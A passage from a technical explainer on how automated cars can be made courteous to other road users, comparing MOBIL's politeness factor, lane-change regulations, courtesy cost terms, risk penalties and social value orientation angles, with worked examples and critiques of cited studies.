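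The amendment loosens the limit when the car is trying to reach a safe stop, for example after a fault, and the car must then aim not to force another vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If its sensors detect no vehicle, it must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The basic form of MOBIL accounts only for known followers.

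A weight and a cap are easier to compare as distances, so the table gives the smallest gap at which the automated car could pull out in the motorway example, if everything else stays the same.

| Rule | Smallest gap to the new follower |
|---|---|
| Regulation No. 79, or No. 157 with 0.4 s to react | 31 m |
| Regulation No. 157 with 1.4 s to react | 36 m |
| MOBIL, p = 0 (safety limit only) | 51 m |
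| MOBIL, p = 0.2 | 52 m |
| MOBIL, p = 0.5 | 79 m |
| MOBIL, p = 1 | 104 m |

MOBIL requires a longer gap than the regulations do, even though its braking limit is higher, at 4 m/s² rather than 3 m/s². The regulations use the braking that a driver would need to keep a one-second gap, while MOBIL uses the braking that the IDM predicts. The normal IDM driver brakes hard to reach a longer gap. If the car pulled in 31 metres ahead of the driver behind, the IDM would predict braking of nearly 12 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. A real driver would probably tolerate a short gap for a few seconds, so MOBIL with these settings may overestimate the burden of a close cut-in.

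At p = 0.2, politeness adds only about a metre to the gap, because the car has a lot to gain from changing lanes. If the gain were only 0.3 m/s², the same p would require a gap of about 95 metres. The caps would not change, because they don't depend on how much the car gains. The main advantage of a weight is that it can stop a car from making someone brake, even mildly, for a trivial gain.

A politeness factor p on its own lets a large gain for the car justify a large loss for other drivers. If the car stood to gain 2 m/s² of acceleration, p = 0.2 would allow the new follower to lose up to 9.8 m/s², roughly the braking of an emergency stop. The safety limit is meant to prevent this, and a planner that uses a politeness factor needs a similar limit.

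### What the rule leaves out

MOBIL compares accelerations at a single moment, so it gives the same weight to a brief slowdown as to a long one. Losing 2 m/s² of acceleration for half a second leaves a driver 1 m/s slower, while losing it for three seconds leaves them 6 m/s slower. A penalty summed over the whole encounter would distinguish the two. The rule also doesn't account for how long the automated car has to wait. At p = 0.5 the car would sit behind the lorry for more than ten seconds while the other driver went past, to spare her some fairly gentle braking.

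MOBIL does not count drivers further back. Kesting and colleagues simulated dense traffic on a ring road, where one lane change could start a jam. The driver behind braked to restore her gap, the next driver reacted late and braked a little more, and eventually someone further back stopped. On a German motorway near Munich, such waves moved backwards at about 15 km/h, some for more than ten kilometres. Even with p = 1, MOBIL would count only the first driver's braking in the new lane.

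Kesting and colleagues apply the incentive rule to discretionary lane changes, which drivers make to improve their own progress. A car at the end of a slip road has to merge, so the politeness factor p may have little influence there unless designers extend the rule.

A fixed formula for the follower's response also leaves out the negotiation between merging drivers. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) uses data from nine pairs of people who met at a merge point in a simulator, where neither had right of way. They could communicate only through the movement of their cars. In one pair, the driver on the left usually braked while the one on the right hardly reacted. The IDM would need different settings for these two people, and the right settings for an unfamiliar driver are not known in advance.

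Those settings also affect how much consideration a driver receives. If the new follower in the motorway example had the aggressive settings, the IDM would predict a loss of about 1.3 m/s² instead of 2.0, because she is content with a shorter gap. The car would then pull out at any p below about 0.8, compared with 0.47 when the follower has the normal settings. This makes sense if she minds less, but acceleration is only a stand-in for how much a person minds. A driver who follows closely because she is late for a hospital appointment may mind a great deal.

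## How can a car be charged for the inconvenience it causes?

The politeness factor uses a neighbouring driver's acceleration at one instant to estimate how much she is inconvenienced. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun and colleagues instead penalize the car for the increase in the other driver's whole cost over the next stretch of driving. Their concern was planners that predict people's reactions and use them to cut in. They argue that what the cost function contains matters more as such planners improve.

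### The courtesy term

The paper uses costs instead of rewards. The car's total cost is

$$C_R = C_{self} + \lambda_c\,C_{court}$$

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress towards its goal. The weight λ_c can be zero or any positive number. The courtesy term is

$$C_{court}=\max\{0,\;C_H(x,u_R,u_H)-C_H^{alt}(x)\}$$

C_H is the human driver's cost when the car follows plan u_R and she makes her best reply u_H, starting from road state x. The baseline, C_H^alt, is the lowest cost she could have had in an alternative world. The formula clips the term at zero, so the car is penalized for leaving her worse off than the baseline but not rewarded for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The clip goes further than the theory by giving gains no weight at all.

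Sun and colleagues try three baselines. All three produce the same result when the human is driving straight ahead and only wants to keep her speed, so the researchers compare them in a case where she is turning right and the automated car is approaching from her left.

| What the car does in the alternative world | What she would do there | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| It is not on the road | Turn at once | Slows and lets her go first |
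| It does whatever lowers her cost most | Turn at once | Slows and lets her go first |
| It repeats its last command, for example by holding its speed | Slow down | Goes first |

If she faces a give-way line, the first two baselines make the car give up its priority, which could surprise the driver behind it.

The car plans ten steps of 0.1 seconds at a time. It therefore looks only one second ahead, and the charge omits any delay that begins later. The effect of the new term is easiest to see in the gradient. Where the charge is above zero,

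$$\frac{dC_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial C_{self}}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial C_{self}}{\partial u_H}\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}+\lambda_c\frac{\partial C_H}{\partial u_R}$$

The middle term made the ego-centric planner push, because it measures what the car gains from her reply. The last term counteracts this by adding the harm that the car's plan does to her. The last term needs no separate part for her reply, because that part is zero at her best reply, as in Sadigh's derivation.

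Sun and colleagues approximate the solution by improving one vehicle's plan while holding the other's fixed, then swapping. The result can depend on the starting plans. If the car's plan assumes the other driver will brake, merging ahead looks best, and if she expects the car to merge, braking looks best.

### What happens as the weight rises

The simulation is at one-tenth scale, so a speed of 0.85 m/s represents 8.5 m/s, or about 31 km/h. At that speed, a car with no courtesy term merges close in front of the human driver, who has to brake. With a moderate weight on courtesy, the car leaves a larger gap and she brakes less. With the highest weight shown, the gap is large enough for her to keep her speed. MOBIL could only allow or forbid a lane change, while the courtesy term also changes how the car carries it out.

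When both vehicles start slightly faster, at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car accelerates and cuts in front of the other driver, while the courteous one slows and merges behind her. At a junction, a selfish car turning left across her path goes immediately and forces her to brake, while a courteous one waits in the middle until she has passed.

In these simulations, the car is given the human's cost function, which it would have to estimate on a real road. Its courtesy term also covers only one person, so being very considerate to one driver can lead the car to obstruct another. In another scenario, an obstacle blocks the automated car's lane and it has to use the oncoming lane, where the human is approaching. If the courtesy term has a high enough weight, the automated car backs up to stop a third car behind it from pulling out in front of the human, because the third car's delay isn't counted.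 Sun and colleagues accept that backing up like this may not be practical on real roads.

### When the baseline changes the decision

Suppose the automated car is at the end of the slip road from the earlier example, and we count only the delay to the driver behind. If the car merges now, it delays her by 3 seconds more than if it waits. But waiting also delays her, because she eases off in case the car pulls out. If that delay is 1 second compared with an empty slip road, merging delays her by 4 seconds compared with the car not being there.

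The car could also hang back further up the slip road, which would delay it by half a second but leave her undisturbed. The table uses a courtesy weight of 2, so it gives the car's gain in seconds minus twice the charge.

| Option | Car's gain | Her loss compared with an empty slip road | Score against absence | Score against waiting, no clip | Score against waiting, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
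| Merge now | +4 | 4 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Wait at the end | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hang back | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

Without the clip, changing the baseline from absence to waiting raises every score by 2, so the car hangs back with either baseline. With the clip, the car gets no credit for sparing her the last second, so it waits at the end instead. If the car couldn't hang back, it would wait under all three versions.

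The same reasoning applies to the paper's own formula. The baseline depends on the state of the road and on what the driver wants, but not on which plan the car is considering, so it cancels out when plans are compared unless some plan would leave her better off than the baseline. No plan can do that when the baseline is a fully cooperative car, because that is already the best she could get. When the baseline is the car's absence, a plan usually can't do it either, except where the car shields her from somebody else. With either baseline, the courtesy term normally leads to the same choice as adding her whole cost to the car's.

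This weakens Sun and colleagues' argument against using her whole cost, which is that the car would be penalized for costs it did not cause and might drive too cautiously. A cost that she bears whatever the car does is the same for every plan, so it cannot change the car's decision. The clip instead removes the car's incentive to help her beyond the baseline. *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the other car's whole reward as its courtesy term. With the same weight and the same model of the driver, it should usually choose the same plan as Sun's car does under the two generous baselines.

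The third baseline, in which the car repeats its last command, has a loophole. Suppose the car has begun to drift towards the other driver's lane. In the baseline for the next step, the car keeps drifting and she has to brake anyway, so the car is charged little or nothing for continuing to drift. A designer could close the loophole by fixing the baseline at the start of the encounter.

A baseline can also matter without a clip. A rule against merges that delay another driver by more than 3.5 seconds would allow this merge if the delay is measured against the car waiting, but forbid it if the delay is measured against the car being absent. In reinforcement learning, where the score adds up over a whole drive, a baseline that the software recomputes at every step may not cancel out, because the car's earlier actions affect it.

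Another approach is to compare actions instead of costs. *How Shall I Drive?* measures how much the car's action differs from the one it could have taken in the human driver's favour. This avoids having to quantify her loss, but the size of a difference in steering may not reflect how much it matters to her.

### Learning what the other driver minds

The charge requires an estimate of C_H, and the usual method is the inverse reinforcement learning described earlier. With Φ as the total of each feature, such as speed or comfort, over a recorded drive, the best weights θ satisfy

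$$\Phi_{recorded}=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi]$$

so that the model's drivers brake, speed and keep their distance as much, on average, as the people in the recordings did.

A courtesy term requires more of these weights than a forecast does. To predict whether a driver will brake for a merging car, the planner needs only the difference between her cost of braking and her cost of holding her speed. To penalize the car for merging, it needs the difference between her cost of braking and what her cost would have been if the car had not merged. She never chooses between those two, because the car has already pulled in.

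Suppose two drivers both have a cost of 0 when nobody disturbs them. For one of them, braking costs 1 and holding her speed in front of the merging car costs 3.2. For the other, the figures are 5 and 7.2. The difference is 2.2 in both cases, so the model predicts that each of them brakes with probability

$$P(\text{brake})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.2}}\approx 90\%$$

Two drivers can look the same in recordings of how they respond to merging cars, even though the correct charge for inconveniencing one is five times as high as for the other. Recordings of their other driving can help distinguish them, for example by showing how quickly each driver returns to her old speed. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on such evidence when the same reward weights are assumed to apply in free traffic and in a merge.

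That assumption can fail for someone who yields out of habit. If she always brakes at a particular slip road because other drivers there never do, the method may estimate that she cares little about her speed. The charge for cutting in front of her is then small, so the car will do it more often. Each time she brakes, the new recording seems to confirm the estimate.

Simulations show that drivers can yield for different reasons. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) gives each simulated driver a lasting trait and a separate intention for the present encounter. Half the drivers are conservative and yield 90% of the time, and half are aggressive and yield 10% of the time, so one in ten of the drivers who yield is aggressive. On the horizontal lanes of the simulated crossing, an aggressive driver who yields wants to travel at about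 8.8 m/s, compared with 9.0 m/s for one who does not, so whether an aggressive driver yields is almost no guide to the speed she would like.

*RIFT* (2025), which trains simulated traffic, produces an aggressive driver by lowering the collision penalty and giving more weight to progress. When a car ahead halts at a stop sign, the aggressive driver tries to overtake and crashes, while the normal one waits. The two differ only in how they weigh their own collisions and progress, even though the waiting driver looks considerate.

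### Do human drivers act as if they were courteous?

Sun and colleagues tested their courtesy term on 153 leftward lane changes from the NGSIM video recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes and tested them on the other 53. The first function had features for speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars. The second had the same features plus courtesy to the driver behind in the target lane.

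On the test set, the function with courtesy produced paths that were closer to the recorded ones and left longer gaps for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues plot the distances between planned and recorded paths but don't state an average, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The function with courtesy also fitted the training data better, but they rightly treat this only as a sanity check, because an extra feature almost always improves the fit.

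Adding courtesy made the learned weight on speed about a hundred times smaller and the weight on jerk about a hundred times larger. The resulting car merges more smoothly, but some of that smoothness may come from the higher penalty on jerk rather than from courtesy itself. A driver may also leave a long gap partly out of worry about being hit from behind.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, studied 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts, two in the United States and one in Germany. Their version of courtesy compares what the other driver would probably do with and without the car:

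$$R_{court}=e^{-D_{KL}\left[P(u_O\mid \text{car absent})\,\|\,P(u_O\mid \text{car's plan})\right]}$$

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they are identical, which gives the highest possible reward of 1. Suppose a driver in the roundabout would keep her speed with 90% probability if the other car were absent. If that car's plan lowers the probability to 80%, the reward is about 0.96, and if it lowers it to 20%, the reward is about 0.32. The formula measures how much her behaviour changes, not how much she minds, so it would also penalise a change that suited her.

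Wang and colleagues combined this courtesy reward with an egoistic reward and a "confidence" reward for making the other driver's response predictable, then estimated how much weight each human driver put on the three. Courtesy accounted for 49% of entering drivers' behaviour where the entrances had stop signs. Where drivers had to yield instead, it accounted for 31% at the American roundabout and 14% at the German one.

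Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to traffic rules and culture. One weakness of the measure is that a driver who stops at a stop sign only because the law requires it still scores as courteous, because she doesn't disturb the people in the roundabout. The comparison between countries is weaker still, because it rests on one roundabout in each country, with 25 pairs from one and 26 from the other.

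The error figures give mixed support to the idea that people are courteous. Over one second, a model based only on courtesy reproduced drivers' paths less accurately than one based only on self-interest. Its mean squared error was 4.2% higher for drivers entering the roundabout and 10.7% higher for those already in it. Estimating each driver's mix of motives during the encounter did better. With starting weights taken from the overall statistics, this method cut the error by 18.9% for entering drivers and 3.4% for those inside.

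The courtesy-only model cut the error by 68.7% in encounters that the algorithm had classed as mostly courteous. Some of that reduction is expected, because the algorithm chose those encounters for how well courtesy explained them. The results are consistent with some drivers being considerate some of the time, and they give little reason to assume the same level of human courtesy in every encounter.

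Even a perfect estimate of how courteous people are would not determine how much weight a car should give courtesy. Sun and colleagues warn that a car perhaps should not optimise a model of human drivers, and suggest that designers could choose a higher weight, especially for cars with nobody on board.

### Scoring courtesy in recorded traffic

Chang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Driver Character*, use courtesy to control simulated drivers, so that developers can test an automated car against both selfish and considerate traffic. They score the path y_B of driver B by its effect on driver A:

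$$\psi(y_B)=\mathbb{E}[r(Y_A)\mid x,y_B]-\mathbb{E}[r(Y_A)\mid x]$$

Here x is the scene so far, Y_A is A's future path and r is her reward, measured as her average speed. The baseline is A's expected reward, averaged over everything B might do. The score is not clipped, so a positive value means B helped A and a negative value means B held her up.

One prediction model supplies both expectations, so the researchers could label recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset without human judges. They then trained a second model to produce a path with a requested level of courtesy. The correlation between the requested level and the score of the resulting path was 0.60 across all interactive scenes and 0.79 in those with larger scores. More courteous drivers slowed and yielded in other scenes, but at merges they often sped up so as not to block the car behind, which a rule that equated courtesy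 with slow driving would have missed.

The same kind of predictor supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so those correlations show only that the simulated drivers follow the measure, not that a person in car A would find the driving courteous. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their predictor cannot distinguish correlation from causation, the weakness of plan-conditioned prediction described earlier, so the method may rate a forced merge as more courteous than it is.

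Chang (2026) points out in *Towards Scalable Simulation for Human-Centered Autonomy* that, with an average baseline, behaviour that follows the usual pattern scores close to zero because the other driver already expects it. Suppose A averages 12 m/s when B waits and 9 m/s when B merges in front of her.

| Share of drivers in B's position who merge | Speed A can expect | Score for merging | Score for waiting |
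|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 m/s | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 90% | 9.3 m/s | −0.3 | +2.7 |

Waiting scores 3 points better in both rows, so a planner that maximised this score would wait in both cases. But where nearly everyone cuts in, cutting in gets an almost neutral score, even though A loses just as much speed. So a developer who asked for a driver of average courtesy at that junction would get one who cuts in.

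More recent work still focuses on controlling simulated traffic. *SocialDriveGen* shows one simulated car slowing to let another change lanes and, in a second scene, refusing. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) examines which aspects of behaviour a model can recover from recordings well enough to control. This matters for courtesy because no recording contains it directly.

Testing a courteous planner also requires traffic that reacts. *MPCFormer* (2025) therefore tests its socially aware planner in the traffic simulator Vissim instead of replaying NGSIM recordings. It matches the simulator's average speed to the recordings within 2.8% and the number of lane changes within 1.8%. These figures make the traffic plausible overall, but they do not show that a simulated driver loses as much time as a real one when someone cuts in.

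### Charging for risk instead

One way to avoid guessing what other drivers mind is to charge the car for something it can observe. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment*, add a penalty for risk to the car's ordinary cost J:

$$\min\; J+\sum_t P_S\,R_t$$

R_t is the risk that the car perceives at step t, based on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and on how uncertain its measurements are. It is an average over the worst cases, here the worst 10%, for the vehicle that poses the greatest risk. A separate constraint rules out any plan whose risk is above a fixed limit, so the weight P_S affects only how much room the car leaves beyond what that limit requires.

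In simulation, a higher weight on the penalty increased the smallest distance between the car and its neighbours. With a target speed of 15 m/s, the courteous car averaged 14.96 m/s, compared with 14.89 m/s for the same controller without the penalty and 13.80 m/s for an older method. Leaving extra room did not slow the car in these tests, probably because it overtook earlier and found more open road. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement in speed significant, but it is only about 0.5% over the same controller without the penalty.

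This method has no model of the other driver's cost and no baseline, so it avoids the error of treating habit as willingness. But the same penalty could be used in a car designed only for its own safety, and it does not measure delay. In a test on NGSIM traffic, the car drove along the dashed line between two lanes because the vehicles on either side were close to it. Zhang and colleagues call this the best way to be courteous to both of them. A driver behind the car would have been unable to pass in either lane, and the car would have received no penalty for delaying her as long as she kept her distance.

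## What does weighting by social value orientation do?

Sun and colleagues' courtesy term charges a car for what another driver loses. A weight based on social value orientation (SVO) instead adds the other driver's whole reward to the car's own, so the car also gains by doing her a favour. An angle φ sets the weights:

$$U=\cos\varphi\;r_{self}+\sin\varphi\;r_{other}$$

At an angle of 0 degrees, the car's reward depends only on its own outcome. At 45 degrees it weights the car's and the other driver's outcomes equally, and at 90 degrees it depends only on the other driver's. With a negative angle, the car's reward rises when the other driver's outcome gets worse.

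### An angle from experiments with money

The angle comes from psychology experiments in which people divide money between themselves and a stranger. In 1973, Donald Griesinger and James Livingston represented these choices on a plane, with a person's own payoff on one axis and the stranger's on the other, so that a preference could be represented as a direction. In 1988, Wim Liebrand and Charles McClintock published the ring measure, in which the possible payoffs lie on a circle.

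The circle makes the angle easy to read. Suppose an offer at angle α pays 100 cos α pounds to the person choosing and 100 sin α pounds to the stranger. Its value to her is

$$U=100(\cos\varphi\cos\alpha+\sin\varphi\sin\alpha)=100\cos(\varphi-\alpha)$$

which is highest when α equals φ, so her favourite offer reveals her angle. At 0 degrees she takes £100 and leaves the stranger nothing. At 45 degrees each gets about £71. At −45 degrees she gives up £29 of the £100 she could have had in order to make the stranger lose £71.

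*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, which many researchers now use. It sorts people into altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive types by how they prefer to divide resources (*Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider*). *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019), which brought social value orientation into automated driving, cites surveys showing that about half of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic.

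Schwarting and colleagues note that prosocial people tend to want equal outcomes, but the formula leaves this preference out. At 45 degrees, an outcome in which the car gains 4 seconds and the other driver gains nothing scores the same as one in which each gains 2 seconds.

### The merge at different angles

The experiments involve one stranger and pay both people in the same currency. On a road, designers have to decide whose outcomes count and in what units. In the merge from the slip road, going first gains the automated vehicle 4 seconds, costs the driver behind 3 and costs the next driver 2. If L is the loss that the reward counts, the car merges when

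$$4\cos\varphi-L\sin\varphi>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad\tan\varphi<\frac{4}{L}$$

| Who counts as "other" | Loss counted | The car merges if φ is below |
|---|---|---|
| The driver behind | 3 s | 53° |
| Both drivers, added together | 5 s | 39° |
| Both drivers, averaged | 2.5 s | 58° |

A car set to 45 degrees therefore merges if it counts only the loss to the driver behind or averages both drivers' losses, but waits if it adds them. Oddly, averaging can make the car readier to merge on a busy road, because unaffected drivers lower the average. Including a third driver who loses nothing reduces the average loss to 1.7 seconds and raises the threshold to 67 degrees.

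The units matter just as much. If the designers value each second that other people lose at 2 points and each second the car gains at 1, the threshold with one follower falls from 53 to 34 degrees. If they instead measure the car's progress in metres and the follower's delay in seconds, the car's gain of 4 seconds at 15 m/s becomes 60 metres, while the follower's loss stays at 3 seconds. The threshold then rises to 87 degrees, so a car whose angle looks almost entirely altruistic would still cut in. Angles can be compared between two cars only if their rewards use a common unit, such as money.

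Dividing the formula by cos φ shows that the angle is an ordinary weight in another form:

$$\frac{U}{\cos\varphi}=r_{self}+\tan\varphi\;r_{other}$$

If the rewards were the accelerations in MOBIL, a politeness factor of 0.2 would correspond to an angle of about 11 degrees and a factor of 1 to 45 degrees. The same increase in the angle adds more weight on others when the angle is already large. Going from 40 to 45 degrees raises that weight from 0.84 to 1, while going from 80 to 85 degrees raises it from 5.7 to 11.4.

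### Estimating a driver's angle from her motion

Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly to predict human drivers. They model traffic as a game in which every driver maximises her own U over the next few seconds, and they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Sadigh assumes instead that the car leads and the human follows, but Schwarting and colleagues avoid this assumption because in many encounters it is unclear who leads. To find an equilibrium quickly, they replace each driver's optimisation problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, then solve all the conditions together.

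The car estimates a driver's angle by trying out candidates. For each one, it computes the path she would take if that were her angle and compares it with the path she is taking. The likelihood falls with the distance d between the two paths:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(\varphi)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how much error the method tolerates. Suppose σ is 2 metres, an angle of 0 degrees puts the driver 4 metres from her true position, and an angle of 45 degrees puts her 1 metre from it. If these are the only candidates and were equally likely at the start, the car now gives 45 degrees a probability of 87%. The car repeats the estimate as new observations arrive, chooses its own angle, solves the game and carries out the first step of its plan.

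The test used NGSIM recordings of 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The baseline model treated other vehicles as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Other vehicles as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game in which everyone is selfish | 0.947 |
| Game with one fixed angle per driver in each encounter | 0.821 |
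| Game with an angle that changes during the encounter | 0.753 |

The headline improvement of 25% is relative to a model with no interaction. That figure is for squared error, and it makes the typical error in distance about 13% smaller. Compared with the selfish game, the changing angle cuts the squared error by about 20%. This is a useful gain, but it does not show that the angle captures concern for others, because the comparison includes no model that adjusts some other number for each driver, such as the gap she prefers.

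In one recorded merge, the SVO estimate seems to describe what the driver in the main lane is doing at the moment better than what kind of person she is. Two seconds in, she appears selfish and leaves too small a gap. At five seconds she drops back and her estimated angle rises. Once the other car has merged, she closes the gap and appears selfish again. The slider measure, by contrast, rests on the premise that SVO is a stable trait, as de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) explain in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*. Preferences can respond to how another person behaves, and Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) study such changes in *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*. But a driver may also drop back because the other car is now too close to ignore.

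Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). But a greater need to go first could produce the same pattern. Suppose a driver's lane is about to end and merging first saves her 8 seconds, but the model's estimate is 4. The drivers behind her lose 5 seconds in total. Even if she counts everyone equally, she will merge, because 8 is more than 5. With the estimate of 4, her merge fits only an angle below 39 degrees, so she appears more selfish than she is. The same concern led Wang, Yu and colleagues to reject altruism as a way to describe drivers.

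The team's patent application, *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), includes a version that uses the same utility function for every other road user. In that version, the angle is the only way to represent one driver being in more of a hurry than another.

A car can estimate how considerate another driver is only once their paths affect each other, which leaves little time to use the estimate. In a simulated merge, the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees. The estimate was poor while the two vehicles were far apart, became accurate as the automated car neared the end of its lane, and became less accurate again after the merge. The simulated driver also followed the model exactly, which a real driver would not.

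### Predicting her angle and choosing the car's

The car uses its estimate of a human's angle to forecast what that person will do. Designers have to choose the angle in the car's own reward separately, and that angle determines how the car acts on the forecast.

Consider the merge from the point of view of the driver behind. If she lets the car in, it gains 4 seconds and she loses 3. If she counts only those two outcomes, she yields when

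$$4\sin\varphi_H>3\cos\varphi_H,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad\varphi_H>37^\circ$$

An automated car with an angle of 0 and a good estimate of the other driver's angle would merge in front of a driver at 60 degrees and wait for one at 20, so the considerate driver would lose 3 seconds and the selfish one nothing. A car at 45 degrees that counted the losses of both following drivers would wait in either case, because those losses outweigh its gain however willing the drivers are to yield.

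Schwarting and colleagues show the benefit of the forecast in a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. The automated car waits for two selfish drivers, then turns when a third, altruistic driver slows down and opens a gap. Without the forecast, the car might have had to wait for the road to clear, which would also have held up anyone behind it. But the car could correctly predict that the third driver would slow down and still be inconsiderate if the turn made her lose too much time.

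The paper doesn't specify what the car's own angle should be. It suggests that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but also that the user could set it, or that the car could become more competitive while merging. It defines socially compliant driving as driving that others can predict, so a car that pushes in could qualify on a road where everybody does. The patent application's broadest claim covers estimating other road users' scores and using those scores to plan. A later claim adds choosing a score for the car itself.

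### A car that learns to help a pedestrian

Solving a game several times a second takes a lot of computation. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, moved that computation into training. They used the SVO formula as the reward for reinforcement learning, with one term for the car's objective and one for a pedestrian's. They trained separate policies at angles between 0 and 90 degrees, on a straight road with one simulated pedestrian who wanted to cross.

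To learn consideration, the car needs a pedestrian who reacts to it. Crosato and colleagues gave theirs a "motivation" M between 0 and 1, which measures willingness to cross and changes gradually:

$$M(t+1)=\alpha M(t)+(1-\alpha)\hat M(t)$$

The new term M̂ depends on the time the pedestrian has to cross ahead of the car and on the acceleration the pedestrian perceives. Suppose α is 0.8, the pedestrian's motivation is 0.2, and the car brakes early enough to bring M̂ to 0.9. The motivation rises to 0.34 after one step and passes 0.5 after three. A car that brakes late makes the pedestrian hesitate longer.

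The trained cars learned "short-stopping", in which a driver stops well before the crossing to show that it is safe to walk. They learned this without being programmed to, because it got the pedestrian across sooner and, at higher social value orientation angles, the car shared in the pedestrian's reward.

The same training can also teach a car to discourage pedestrians from crossing. Crosato and colleagues point out that the car learns how its acceleration affects a pedestrian's decision and can use this to help or hinder the crossing. They report driving styles from aggressive to prosocial with no loss of pedestrian safety, but they tested this with a simulated pedestrian whose response to braking was known. At the extreme setting of exactly 90 degrees, the formula gives the car no reward for its own progress, so the car gains nothing by driving on after the pedestrian has crossed.

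### When both sides have an angle

It might seem that traffic would always run better if both drivers had higher angles. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, show mathematically that this can fail even in simple games between two players. They study quadratic costs, in which each player's cost depends on the squares and products of both players' actions. A small example shows what can go wrong. Let u₁ and u₂ be how much two drivers speed up as they approach the same gap, and let driver 1's cost be

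$$C_1=u_1^2+u_1u_2+a_1u_1$$

The middle term is the cost of both speeding up together, and a₁ reflects how much of a hurry she is in. Driver 2's cost has the same form, with a₂. If both have the same angle φ, driver 1's best reply is

$$u_1=-\frac{1+\tan\varphi}{2}\,u_2-\frac{a_1}{2}$$

When both are selfish and driver 2 speeds up by 1 m/s, driver 1 slows by half a metre per second. At 45 degrees she slows by a full metre per second. Driver 2 then has more room and speeds up further, so driver 1 slows again. The difference between their actions in equilibrium is

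$$u_1-u_2=\frac{a_2-a_1}{1-\tan\varphi}$$

At 40 degrees the difference is about six times as large as between selfish drivers, and at 45 degrees there is no finite solution unless both drivers are in exactly the same hurry. Real cars have limits on speed and braking, so one might nearly stop while the other sped ahead, even if one driver was only slightly more rushed. Calderone and Oishi derive the conditions under which equilibria diverge like this. They also find that in some games a single player's optimisation has no solution above a cutoff angle, which can happen if the other player's cost keeps falling as the first moves away. A designer who raises a car's angle should therefore check how the planner behaves at the new value rather than assume that the car will drive more gently.

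Angles also do not determine who should go first. Suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge at the same time. The first to cross earns 4 points and the other earns 1. If both wait, neither earns anything, and if both go, they crash and lose 1,000 each. At every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, a driver does best to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. Even two perfect altruists therefore need something else, such as a priority rule, to settle the order.

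*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that good coordination requires complementary angles, with one side claiming priority and the other yielding. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people in a computer game. One player controlled the speed of a pedestrian and the other the speed of a vehicle, on crossing paths. Players earned points for passing first and lost points for changing speed, with a large penalty for colliding. The researchers calculated both players' angles at every moment. In the best encounters the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90 degrees, while in collisions the sum stayed lower.

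The way they calculated the angles makes this finding less informative than it sounds. The tangent of a player's angle is the other player's reward divided by the player's own. Both rewards depend on average speed so far, but a player's own reward also includes a factor k, which compares current speed with the human average. If the scaling for pedestrians and vehicles follows whoever is moving, the average speeds cancel when the two tangents are multiplied:

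$$\tan\theta_{ped}\cdot\tan\theta_{veh}=\frac{1}{k_{ped}\,k_{veh}}$$

The angles add up to 90 degrees exactly when this product is 1, meaning one player is moving faster than average and the other slower by a matching amount. The sum falls below 90 degrees when the two are moving fast overall. The sum therefore measures whether one of them has given way, but not how much either cares about the other.

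The later experiments are stronger evidence that the ideas are useful. Yang and colleagues instructed language models to make the outcome predictable, take a complementary role, and recognise who has the advantage. They then trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had 24 new participants play against them. Together, human and software scored nearly four times as high as with an uninstructed version, 43% higher than two humans playing each other, and 12% higher than with a version told simply to put avoiding collisions ahead of passing first.

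In separate tests against replayed human movements, the instruction about complementary roles lowered the estimated probability of a collision even when used alone. But when copies of the same software played each other, those without the principle about advantage scored lower, as expected from the bridge example, because identical players need some difference in their positions to decide who goes first.

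The instructions encouraged the vehicle to be more assertive because it had less to lose in a collision, 100 points compared with the pedestrian's 150. This can raise the combined score, since one of them has to yield. Applying that principle on a real street would be uncomfortable, because the person more likely to be hurt would give way to the car.

### Can one angle describe a driver?

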